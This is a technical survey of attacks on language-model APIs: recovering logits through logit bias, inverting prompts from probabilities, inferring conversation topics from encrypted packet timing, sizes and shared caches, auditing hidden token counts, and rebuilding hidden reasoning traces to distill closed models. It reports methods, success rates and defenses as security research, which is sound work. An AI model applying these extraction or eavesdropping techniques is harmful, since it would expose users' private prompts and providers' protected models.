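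OpenAI still returns log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, according to its current developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, and any token outside the top 20 is given a value of −9999. Support varies by model. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 returned them when a customer turned reasoning off. So when OpenAI hides a reasoning trace, it generally also withholds the probabilities of the reply that follows.

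Dong's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini as a way for developers to see why the model chose one word over another. A developer later asked on Google's forum why newer models didn't return them, and was told that this was intentional for the Gemini 3 series (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a compatibility mode for software written for OpenAI's service, and lists log-probabilities and logit bias among the settings that Claude ignores.

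Withholding probabilities doesn't prevent an attacker from recovering logits if customers can still set a token's bias. Suppose a token appears in the reply when its bias is 4 but not when it is 3. Its logit is then between 3 and 4 below the leading token's, and further trials can narrow that range as far as the attacker likes. Carlini and colleagues' best method without probabilities took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when they could also see probabilities. They suggested replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens, which would stop the attack while still letting developers block unwanted words.

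Chen and Gong's *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026) shows that a bias can reveal even the constant that earlier attacks left undetermined. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing visible to a customer. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. The rounding of a logit plus a bias therefore depends on the logit's size, and this can change which token the model chooses. Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic, Chen and Gong recover a pair of logits exactly from at most 52 tokens of output. In a separate experiment, they extracted a small model's whole last layer, up to the usual linear transformation, using only the tokens it chose.

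Chen and Gong also propose fixing the new leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. This hides the constant but not the differences between logits, so the older, slower attack still works on any service that accepts a bias and reliably returns the top token.

### From probabilities back to the prompt

Probabilities also carry information about the text the model has just read. A prompt about Paris may raise the probabilities of many related words, including ones the model is unlikely to use. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to write out the original prompt from these small shifts. For each prompt, they recorded the probability that a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gave to every possible next token. They then cut each list into 42 pieces, which the second model read as though they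 were words. When they tested it on Meta's Llama 2, the second model reproduced 27% of the prompts exactly.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the low-rank result to improve the method in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. Since each list of probabilities lies in a d-dimensional space, d numbers can represent it with no loss. This compression let them give the second model the probabilities from many successive tokens of the reply. In one test, the share of prompts that model recovered exactly rose from 17% to 60%.

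Both methods need the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, or enough of them to calculate the rest. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that even the top 20 logits are enough to do better than chance at predicting features of the input that the question hadn't asked about. As few as 100 examples were enough to train the predictor. These features reveal much less than the full prompt would, but 20 is the number that OpenAI offers.

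Other methods reconstruct a prompt from the text of replies alone, so providers can't block them by withholding probabilities. *PTP* (2026) needs only one reply, and reports that an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues needed about 64. These methods work best when the reply closely reflects the prompt. For example, a business's standing instructions to its assistant tend to shape everything the assistant writes.

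A reasoning trace also comes before the reply, so an inverter of this kind could in principle recover the trace from the reply's probabilities. Under the rule against log-probabilities for reasoning models, outsiders don't get that data and have to rebuild traces from answers and summaries.

### Exact inversion needs the hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) argues that a transformer practically never gives two different prompts the same hidden state. If so, the hidden state identifies the prompt exactly, and the paper's algorithm, SipIt, recovers the prompt from that state.

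SipIt recovers the prompt one token at a time. It tries possible first tokens, computes the hidden state each would produce, and keeps the token whose hidden state matches the real one at that position. It then repeats this for each later token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each position takes at most 32,000 attempts. The person running SipIt needs the hidden states at every position and the ability to run the model, which normally means having its weights.

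A customer has neither, and different prompts can produce the same text. A model will answer 21 when asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 or for the product of 3 and 7. Even a complete, exact list of probabilities would reveal only the last hidden state, in unknown coordinates, and not the states at earlier positions that SipIt needs to work one token at a time. The customer would therefore have to test whole prompts, and there are about 10^45 possible prompts of ten tokens. Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess the prompt instead, but its guesses are often wrong.

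"Invertible" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary mathematics. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that several components of a transformer, including normalization and attention, can turn different lists of numbers into the same output. The network as a whole is invertible only in that different sequences of real tokens, which are far fewer than all possible lists of numbers, produce different outputs.

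The result applies to the trace, which is a sequence of tokens like any other. If a provider withheld the trace's text but released its hidden states, anyone who could run the model could recover the text.

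## What do delays, packet sizes and token counts reveal?

Even if a provider stops returning probabilities, the time its model takes to answer still depends on the hidden reasoning, and both customers and eavesdroppers can measure that time. A customer also knows the question, reads the reply and gets a bill that lists the number of reasoning tokens. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can't read the text because the service encrypts it, but can still see when each packet of data passes and how large it is.

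The customer may want to learn how the model reached its answer, which the provider keeps secret, while the eavesdropper usually wants to learn what the customer asked. Most of the research is about eavesdroppers.

### What a trace's length gives away

If a customer waits 40 seconds for the first word of a reply from a model that generates about 100 tokens a second, the model probably wrote about 4,000 hidden tokens first. This estimate is rough because part of the wait may be time in a queue, but the customer can get the exact count from the bill. An eavesdropper can measure the same delay but has to guess the model's speed, perhaps by timing its replies to their own questions.

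If a trace always has fewer than 32,000 tokens, its length conveys at most 15 bits of information, because 2^15 is 32,768. In practice it conveys less, because anyone who has read the question can partly predict the length.

Those few bits can still be useful. A long trace suggests that the problem was hard or that the first attempt failed. Its length can also indicate the method. In the earlier example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, an outsider put the odds at three to one that the model used Euclid's algorithm rather than prime factors. If traces using Euclid's algorithm exceed 300 tokens one time in ten, and traces using prime factors do so seven times in ten, then a bill showing more than 300 reasoning tokens changes the odds to seven to three in favor of factoring. But the count contains none of the steps, and it can't distinguish two methods whose traces are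 equally long.

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, tested how much the length of visible output reveals. A translation takes more tokens in some languages than in others, and they used the token count to identify the language with a precision above 75% in three translation models. They also identified the category that a model had assigned to a text, with a precision above 70%, and showed that an attacker can recover the token count from timing over a network. Both tasks only required choosing from a short list of labels, which takes just a few bits of information.

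### Why faster models leak more through timing

The timing of a reply can reveal more than its length, because providers now speed up their models in ways that make some tokens faster than others. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses at once, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, and the process starts again from there. Predictable text therefore comes out faster.

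In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) compared models' speed on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program that tests for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy ones.

They then recorded the gaps between packets, as an eavesdropper could. On open models with various speed-up methods, they could tell medical conversations from programming ones with 89.5% to 99.8% success after ten messages. On ChatGPT's website, where they also used packet sizes, one message was enough for about 80% success. They also picked the right language out of ten about half the time. These patterns don't last, though. About a month after they trained a classifier on GPT-3.5's timing, its accuracy suddenly fell to chance,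 presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes instead. When the large model accepts several guesses at once, the tokens can leave together in one larger packet, so the sizes show where the guesses were right. The researchers recorded this pattern for 50 medical questions and trained a classifier to identify the question from it. When the server was more than 1,500 miles away, the classifier was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Classifying by the time between packets was only 14.4% accurate with the same server, and 6.4% accurate under simulated heavy load.

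That result depends on favorable conditions. It fell to 24% when the model's temperature was 1.0, because the replies varied more. In local tests where the attacker had trained on reworded versions of the questions, accuracy was at most 40%.

A customer can exploit speculative decoding too. One method Wei and colleagues tested takes its guesses from a stored collection of text, so any group of tokens that arrives together must be in the collection. They requested a lot of text, noted these groups, and recovered about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a collection of 120,000 conversations. They could recover this hidden text word for word only because the same words appeared in the visible reply.

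When the trace is hidden, the customer sees only the total time, and can divide the billed token count by it to get the average speed. A trace that ran at 200 tokens a second instead of 100 may have been more predictable, or the server may have been less busy. The customer therefore learns the trace's length and a noisy measure of its predictability.

### Shared caches

Providers also save time by caching the work a model does on a prompt. When a new prompt begins with the same text, the model reuses that work and starts its reply sooner. If customers share the cache, a fast reply can mean that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

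Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed how long the first token of the response took. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for fresh random prompts, and counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI for one of its models, shared a cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them.

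Gu and colleagues also used the test to infer the undisclosed architecture of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into lists of numbers. They found that the model reuses its work on the opening of a prompt, which is possible only if its processing of each token doesn't depend on later ones. They concluded that it is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chat models.

Gu and colleagues couldn't recover unknown prompts. In principle, an attacker could guess a prompt one token at a time and keep the guess that gets the fastest response. But Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and every guess enters the cache and spoils the next measurement. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) does recover prompts one token at a time, but Gu and colleagues point out that this was in a simulation without network delays, where the attacker could clear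 the cache between guesses and needed more than 200 measurements per token. On real services, an attacker can use a shared cache mainly to confirm a prompt they already suspect.

### Reading encrypted conversations

Most assistants send a reply a token or so at a time, so the user can start reading before it is finished. Encryption adds a fixed amount to the size of each message, so message sizes reveal the length of each token. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several smaller companies all sent replies this way.

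Many sentences fit the same sequence of word lengths. In a sentence about a woman who has one thing with a four-letter name and another with a five-letter name, nearly 800,000 pairs of English words could fill the gaps. So Weiss and colleagues trained a language model on GPT-4's replies to turn sequences of lengths into sentences. It learned GPT-4's stock phrases and did best on opening sentences, closely reconstructing 27% of them and getting the topic of 53% (29% and 55% in a draft of the study). For whole replies, it got the topic of 38% and reproduced about 1% exactly. The test for a correct topic was generous, because a sentence about alcohol and sleep counted as a match for one about alcohol and the liver.

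*Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes how Cloudflare responded by adding padding of random length to each token it sent. Carlini and Nasr wrote later in 2024 that all the services had fixed the problem. But packet sizes from OpenAI's developer service still leaked information in 2025, when two Microsoft researchers tried an attack that aimed only to identify the topic.

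In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to detect the money laundering questions from the sizes and timing of the packets. The classifiers scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, on a scale where 100% is perfect detection and guessing scores about 50%.

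For the same number of models, they also estimated that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. They acknowledge that this is an extrapolation. The test used so few unrelated questions that a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would be hard to detect, yet that rate would produce five false alarms for every conversation correctly flagged.

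OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. Other providers declined or never replied. When Microsoft padded the replies of GPT-4o mini, the attack's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or thought the remaining risk was probably no longer practical, but found that their classifiers kept improving with more training data.

Later work has tried to identify more labels and recover more text. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models, some of them tuned for reasoning. From encrypted traffic, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the prompt type, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy. The study used only 60 different prompts, and its eavesdropper knew all the possible labels in advance and had examples of each. *NetEcho*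 (2025) aims to recover whole conversations by matching traffic patterns with the text they probably carry, then having a language model write out a likely version.

Eavesdropping takes more work in practice. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which considers traffic analysis as a way for companies to find unauthorized AI programs, notes that the method requires a recording point on the network and a separately trained classifier for each provider, and still yields only a probability.

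### Who checks the count?

Customers need the token count to check their bills, but they have to take the number of hidden tokens on trust.

A provider can overcharge even for text the user can see. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can profit by reporting a plausible way to split the text into more tokens than the model generated. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), the model writes "Morocco" as one token and the provider bills it as three. That paper proposes a statistical test to detect such misreporting. If the text is hidden, a dishonest provider could make up the token count.

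*CoIn* (2025) proposes a check that doesn't show the customer the trace. The provider converts each hidden token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and builds a hash tree from the embeddings. The tree commits the provider to the whole collection, so it can't later swap any item without detection. The customer asks for a small sample and checks that it belongs to the tree. A small neural network then tests whether the sampled tokens are relevant to each other and to the answer, which should catch a provider that pads the trace with junk. But if the customer receives the embeddings themselves, each one carries information about a hidden token.

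*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates how long the reasoning should have been. *Token Inflation* (2026) objects that a predicted length doesn't prove the actual token count. It also notes that the provider controls the evidence in these audits and can often run the audit itself before deciding what to report.

An auditor who can't accurately predict a trace's length from the question and answer can't distinguish an inflated bill from an unusually long trace. When the length is predictable, outsiders learn little from the token count that they couldn't have worked out, so the provider loses little by publishing it. The count is therefore most revealing when a predictive audit is least reliable. Anyone who has extracted a trace can also use the count to check that nothing is missing.

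### What it costs to hide the signals

Providers can hide the sizes and timing of packets, but they pay for it in data or delay.

| Defense | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pad the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes (Wei and colleagues) | 230 times as much text data | Identifying questions falls to chance |
| Add up to 48 random bytes (Wei and colleagues) | 5 to 8 times as much text data | Near chance for two speed-up methods, up to 34% for a third |
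| Combine the tokens from 20 steps (Wei and colleagues) | Text arrives in bursts | 9% to 52%, depending on the method |
| Send a token every 80 milliseconds (Carlini and Nasr) | Under 10% more data, 4 to 13 milliseconds' delay per token | Hides the gaps between tokens |
| Insert fake packets (McDonald and Bar Or) | 2 to 3 times as much traffic | Topic detection for GPT-4o mini falls from 98.1% to 93.3% |

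The 230-fold increase is an overestimate because it leaves out the formatting around each token. Carlini and Nasr found about 150 bytes of formatting per token in Claude 3's replies, so packets padded with 1,024 bytes would be only about eight times as large. Batching adds even less overhead, and several companies already do it for other reasons. McDonald and Bar Or found that sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried. GPT-4o mini was an exception that they couldn't explain.

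Gu and colleagues recommend giving each customer a separate cache instead of a shared one. This should sacrifice little of the benefit of caching, since strangers rarely send prompts with long identical openings. A provider can also keep a shared cache and delay fast responses until they take as long as slow ones, which still saves computation but no longer gives customers faster replies. *Isonomy* (2026) measures success by how well the best possible classifier could distinguish cached from uncached responses using one release time, and reports nearly the throughput of a fully shared cache. *Mirage* (2026) also equalizes the time to the first token, but its guarantee covers the rest of the reply only if the later gaps reveal nothing more about the cache.

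None of this hides the length of a reasoning trace from the customer. To hide it, the provider would have to make both the token count and the response time less exact. Rounding the count to the nearest 1,000 would leave about 32 possible values below 32,000, or about 5 bits of information instead of 15. But at 100 tokens a second, the customer could recover much of the lost detail by timing the reply, unless the provider also held each reply until the next ten-second mark. That would add five seconds to the average wait, and the rounded charges would be fair only over many requests. These drawbacks are large compared with the benefit of hiding ten bits that contain none of the reasoning.

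### Why these attacks miss the hidden reasoning

The attacks that recover text depend on the service sending that text in small pieces. For a hidden trace, the provider instead sends either nothing or an encrypted copy. Without padding, the copy's size shows roughly how many characters the trace has, but not the individual token lengths that Weiss and colleagues' method needs. A reasoning summary is more exposed because the service may stream it like any other visible text.

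The *Whisper Leak* results include OpenAI's o1-mini, which hid its reasoning. The attack, which infers a conversation's topic, scored 98.9% on that model using packet sizes alone, but at most 64.6% using timing alone. Almost all of the signal therefore came from the visible reply. The attack scored above 99% on DeepSeek-R1, but that model sends its reasoning openly. The newer benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues also includes reasoning models, but its classifiers predict only labels such as "mathematical reasoning", not the text of a reasoning trace.

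None of these studies reconstructed a hidden reasoning trace from timing, traffic or token counts. Even a fully successful eavesdropper would get only the conversation that the customer already has. Someone who wants the reasoning would do better to start as a customer, with the question, the answer and any summary, try to reconstruct the reasoning from those, and check its length against the token count.

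## Can the reasoning be rebuilt from answers and summaries?

A customer who has the question, the answer and perhaps a summary can guess at the reasoning in between, and can guess better if they know something about how such models usually reason. Trace inversion gets that knowledge from models whose traces are visible.

### Three stages of trace inversion

Zhang and colleagues first collected a surrogate model's traces and answers for 10,000 questions from the public collection OpenThoughts-114k. They also needed a summary of each trace, in the style that the target's customers see. OpenAI doesn't publish how it summarizes traces, so the researchers wrote a prompt that makes a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, imitate its summaries, which are a few short first-person paragraphs, each under a bold heading. The imitations were nearly as long as GPT-5.4 mini's real summaries, and about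 the same share had bold headings (94% and 93%).

They then train another copy of the Qwen model to write the surrogate's trace t′ when it receives the question x′, the answer y′ and the summary b′. This copy is the inversion model. Its training minimizes the average, over all the examples, of

−log p(t′ | x′, y′, b′),

where p is the probability that the inversion model gives to the surrogate's whole trace. That probability is a product with one factor per token, and the logarithm turns it into a sum, so every token adds its own penalty. A token that the model considered 99% likely adds 0.01, and one that it considered 1% likely adds 4.6. For targets that show no summary, Zhang and colleagues train a separate model without b′.

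In the second stage, they ask the target, GPT-5.4 mini, 10,000 different questions and give the inversion model each question with the target's answer and summary. The inversion model writes a trace that the surrogate might have produced to reach that answer. In the third stage, they train a student to write the rebuilt trace followed by the target's real answer, given only the question. The loss has the same form as before.

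The 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28, or less than two cents each. That excludes the cost of training the two models, for which Zhang and colleagues used eight data-center graphics processors.

No stage uses the target's real traces, so any similarity between the rebuilt traces and the real ones must come from the question, the answer, the summary, or tendencies that the surrogate and the target share.

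### How closely do rebuilt traces match real ones?

Zhang and colleagues measured this with DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public, as the target. Their main score is token-overlap F1, which runs from 0 to 100. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the percentage of the rebuilt trace's tokens that also appear in the real trace, and R is the percentage of the real trace's tokens that also appear in the rebuilt one. They also report ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, not necessarily side by side.

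| How the trace was written | Average length in tokens | F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone, with summary | 979 | 35.36 | 17.60 |
| Prompting alone, no summary | 1,040 | 37.58 | 17.97 |
| Inversion, weak surrogate, with summary | 4,972 | 52.76 | 24.84 |
| Inversion, weak surrogate, no summary | 5,434 | 49.01 | 21.73 |
| Inversion, R1 as its own surrogate, with summary | 5,767 | 64.42 | 29.17 |

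Inversion beats prompting on both measures, but part of the improvement may be due to length. R1's real traces averaged 6,131 tokens, so a 979-token text can contain at most about a sixth of an average trace.

F1 also ignores word order, so "the first number divides the second" and "the second number divides the first" have an F1 of 100. If the real trace found the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 with Euclid's algorithm and the rebuilt one compared prime factors, the two would still share the numbers, the answer, and dozens of words such as "divide", "so" and "wait". ROUGE-L partly accounts for order, and on that measure inversion with the weak surrogate and a summary leads prompting by only about seven points.

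The overlap between two real traces from the same model would be a useful baseline for the F1 score. *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling* (2025) counted repeated phrases in the traces that a small relative of R1 wrote for competition mathematics problems. Across two runs, more than 90% of the two-token sequences occurred at least twice. That figure includes repeats within a single run, so it isn't directly comparable with F1, but it shows that much of a trace is stock phrasing. An inversion model could therefore reach an F1 of 53 without recovering half of the reasoning.

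The choice of surrogate probably raised the scores too. The weak surrogate, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already picked up R1's way of writing because its developers trained it on R1's outputs. An outsider who wants to rebuild the traces of an unrelated closed model has no such surrogate.

The scores show that the inversion model writes at about the right length, on the right subject, and in R1's style, but they can't show whether it recovered the method R1 used or the point where R1 revised its reasoning.

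### What the students learned

Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness by training two student models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and testing them on competition mathematics (MATH500), questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam (JEEBench), and programming (LiveCodeBench, or LCB). The scores below are percentages, with GPT-5.4 mini as the target.

| Training text | Qwen MATH500 | Qwen JEEBench | Qwen LCB | Llama MATH500 | Llama JEEBench | Llama LCB |
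|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| Target's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Target's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 | 48.8 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Traces rebuilt with weak surrogate | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 9.8 |
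| Traces rebuilt with R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 | 52.4 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| Traces rebuilt with R1, no summaries | 71.8 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 47.2 | 16.6 | 9.7 |

With the weak surrogate, the Qwen student scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on rebuilt traces and 19.7% after training on the surrogate's own traces. The outputs of GPT-5.4 mini clearly caused this difference. But the student scored 28.3% before any training, so the surrogate's own traces had harmed it, and the rebuilt traces improved it by about three points. The weak surrogate, a free model with about a fifth as many parameters as the student, scores 32.6% on the same test. The copier therefore ended up with a student slightly worse at these questions than the surrogate they started with.

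With R1 as the surrogate, the Qwen student scored 43.7% on JEEBench whether it trained on rebuilt traces or on R1's own, so GPT-5.4 mini's outputs added nothing. On MATH500, they raised the Qwen student's score by about four points, but the Llama student scored seven points higher with R1's traces alone. The outputs probably helped so little because R1 is as good as the target model. R1 scores 87.1% on JEEBench, and GPT-5.4 mini scores 85.1%.

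The largest gain was on MATH500, where the Llama student scored 36 points higher with rebuilt traces than with summaries and answers. Its score with rebuilt traces was only ten points higher than before training. Training on the target's answers alone had lowered the score from 42.1% to 13.0%, and adding the summaries raised it slightly, to 16.4%. Most of the 36-point gap is therefore damage from training on the answers. The Qwen student, which fell to 1.6% on JEEBench, probably stopped giving usable answers rather than losing its knowledge of physics.

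The better evidence for inversion comes from the tests with R1 as the target and the weak surrogate, where the target was far ahead. The Qwen student scored 36.3% on JEEBench, eight points higher than before training and higher than the surrogate itself, though it reached 43.7% when trained on R1's real traces. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to help most when the target is much stronger than any surrogate. This result supports them, but the surrogate had already learned from R1.

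Training on rebuilt traces didn't improve the Qwen student's coding, and the Llama student got worse at coding with every kind of training text, including R1's real traces. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rebuilt traces have a mathematical style that doesn't suit programming, and that their format doesn't match the one the test requires.

With R1 as the surrogate, the Qwen student's score on JEEBench's exam questions rose from 38.8% with 5,000 queries to 43.7% with 10,000 and 44.5% with 15,000. Withholding summaries lowered student scores by up to about five points on MATH500 and two or three on JEEBench, so a provider that stopped showing summaries would gain only modest protection against this method.

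### Why a rebuilt trace can teach better than the real one

When R1 served as both surrogate and target, the Qwen student scored 74.4% on MATH500 with rebuilt traces and 72.2% with real ones, a difference of 11 problems out of 500. The Llama student gained about as much in the version without summaries. On JEEBench, though, the Qwen student did clearly better with real traces, scoring 43.7% compared with 37.1% for rebuilt ones.

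Zhang and colleagues give an example in which positive numbers x and y satisfy x³ + y³ = x − y, and the task is to show that x² + y² < 1. In the excerpt they print, R1's real trace tries a theorem about averages, then a substitution, then a rearranged inequality, and gives up on each. The rebuilt trace sets t = y/x, which turns x² + y² into

(1 − t)(1 + t²)/(1 + t³).

This is less than 1 exactly when t(2t² − t + 1) is positive, which it always is because t is positive and the quadratic factor has no real roots. The inversion model had the finished proof, so it could leave out the failed attempts. A student with a limited number of examples then spends more of its training on steps that work.

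A trace can be useful when many of its details are false. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) corrupted 70% of the digits in a set of training traces, and the student's average score fell by only 4.3 points. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps did far more harm. The student seems to learn mainly when to break up a problem, check a result or try something else, and an inversion model can supply that pattern without recovering the target's actual reasoning. The best trace may also depend on the student. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a teacher model rewrites the student's own draft, usually as a chain of three to seven steps.

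But knowing the answer can also make a trace worse for training. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-8B write two sets of traces for 935 math problems. For the first set, the model was given only the problem. For the second, it was also given the right answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. They kept only traces that ended correctly and trained a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on the first set scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on the second scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad-style problems, the gap was 27 points.

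Accuracy fell by only about one point when Lee and colleagues showed the model the answer without asking it to reason toward it. The worst traces stated the answer early and then justified it, which doesn't help a student who doesn't yet know the answer. In those traces, deleting just the line where the answer first appeared recovered 83% of the lost accuracy.

This may explain why trace inversion avoids the problem. The inversion model is given the answer, but it was trained only on examples that R1 and a small related model generated while still working out an answer. It therefore learns to write as if it were still working out the answer too. A general-purpose model that is given the answer and told to explain it has not had this training.

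An instruction to hide the answer isn't a good substitute. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a trace depends on an answer that its writer could see. One measure counts the answer's distinctive words in the trace. Another is the average drop in the writer's uncertainty about each next token when it can see the answer:

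H(next token | question, trace so far) − H(next token | question, answer, trace so far).

A third measures how much reading the trace helps someone predict the answer. When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the traces looked more independent of the answer but followed it more closely. The first score fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, while the second rose from 47.5 to 52.5.

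Peng and colleagues got better results by having the model write an outline of abstract steps, such as "plan", "infer" and "backtrack", before filling it in. In one comparison, a student trained on traces from a refined version of this method scored 55.1 on a test of open-ended questions, compared with 45.2 for a student trained on ordinary traces, which the teacher wrote without seeing an answer. Reconstruction can therefore produce better training text than ordinary reasoning, but it requires care about how the model uses the answer.

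### Two later methods

*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes rebuilding the reasoning without a trained inversion model. An ordinary model, by default one of DeepSeek's, receives the question and the target model's complete answer and writes a first-person solution in five stages, from understanding the problem to checking the result. If the solution is shorter than the answer, the software prompts for a longer solution. Another model then removes stray remarks about the task and any early statement of the answer.

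The prompt forbids revealing the answer before the end, much like the instruction that backfired for Peng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues trained no student, so they don't report whether it backfires here. They ran the whole process on one MATH-500 problem with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the target, which took about half a minute and produced a trace of 1,297 tokens. They also produced traces for GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3 but didn't score them. *RECAST* shows that the software runs and claims nothing more.

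In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (November 2026), Shen, Fu and colleagues also use only the question and the final reply, but they train one reconstruction model to work for many targets and test it much more thoroughly. They gave 433 programming problems to four open models and kept each model's real trace and reply. They then showed every question and reply to the same four models and asked each to invent a trace that could have led to that reply. This produced 4 × 4 × 433 = 6,928 pairs, each with a real trace z⁺ and an invented trace z⁻ for the same reply.

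A model with 4 billion parameters learned to prefer the real traces. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β[log(R(z⁺)/R₀(z⁺)) − log(R(z⁻)/R₀(z⁻))]).

R(z) is the probability that the model now gives to trace z for that question and reply, and R₀(z) is the probability it gave before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls when training multiplies the real trace's probability by a larger factor than the invented trace's. Trace inversion trains the model only to imitate real traces, whereas this method also trains it to favor them over plausible fakes.

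Shen and colleagues used a better test of fidelity than word overlap. They took math problems on which two open models had given the same final answer in different words, and rebuilt a trace from each reply. Gemini 3.8 Flash then read one model's real trace and judged which rebuilt trace resembled it more. Both rebuilt traces were for the same problem, so the problem's vocabulary favored neither. Gemini picked the trace rebuilt from that model's own reply 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 61% for MiMo, a model family that Shen and colleagues had left out of training. A second judge's figures were slightly lower, from 55% to 58%.

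A reply therefore contains some information about its own trace that the question and final answer don't. The effect is small, though, and some of it may come from rebuilt traces copying the reply's style, because the judge was told to consider phrasing and notation as well as method.

For the closed model GPT-5.6-Luna, Shen and colleagues compared students trained on its replies alone with students that also had rebuilt traces.

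| Method | Input from the target | Test on closed models | Gain for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace inversion (Zhang and colleagues) | Answer, with or without summary | 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini | Up to 15 points on JEEBench over no training, but none over R1's own traces |
| *RECAST* (Wang and colleagues) | Answer | One problem with Claude Sonnet 5.5, unscored examples from two other models | Not measured |
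| Output preferences (Shen and colleagues) | Answer | Student trained on replies from GPT-5.6-Luna | 8.93 points on grade-school math (GSM8K) and 6.40 on MATH-500 over replies alone |

The output-preference method also beat trace inversion in all 12 comparisons that Shen and colleagues ran on open models. With DeepSeek's replies, for example, the student scored 33.2% on MATH-500, compared with 17.0% for a retrained version of trace inversion that had no summaries. The student scored 19.6% with a version of their model that only imitated the same real traces, so most of the improvement came from learning to reject the invented traces.

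These results come from single runs with a very small student model of 1.5 billion parameters that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Before training, it scored 0.2% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score about 25%, so it evidently wasn't answering in the required form. Some of its later improvement must come from learning to do so.

The tests of GPT-5.6-Luna also don't establish whether a copier needs the closed model. The student scored 51.75% on GSM8K and 29.8% on MATH-500 with traces rebuilt from Luna's replies, and 57.85% and 33.2% with traces rebuilt from the replies of DeepSeek, which anyone can download. The open model's replies were at least as useful as the closed model's, as in the comparison of R1 with GPT-5.4 mini.

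### Plausible traces and true ones

A convincing trace doesn't show that the hidden model reasoned that way, and neither does a student that learns successfully from it. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether their traces match GPT-5.4 mini's. They reasonably argue that this doesn't matter to someone copying the model to improve a student. Javaheri and colleagues go further by using an untrained model to expand summaries into rough traces, which need not be faithful because later reinforcement learning makes up for the inaccuracies.

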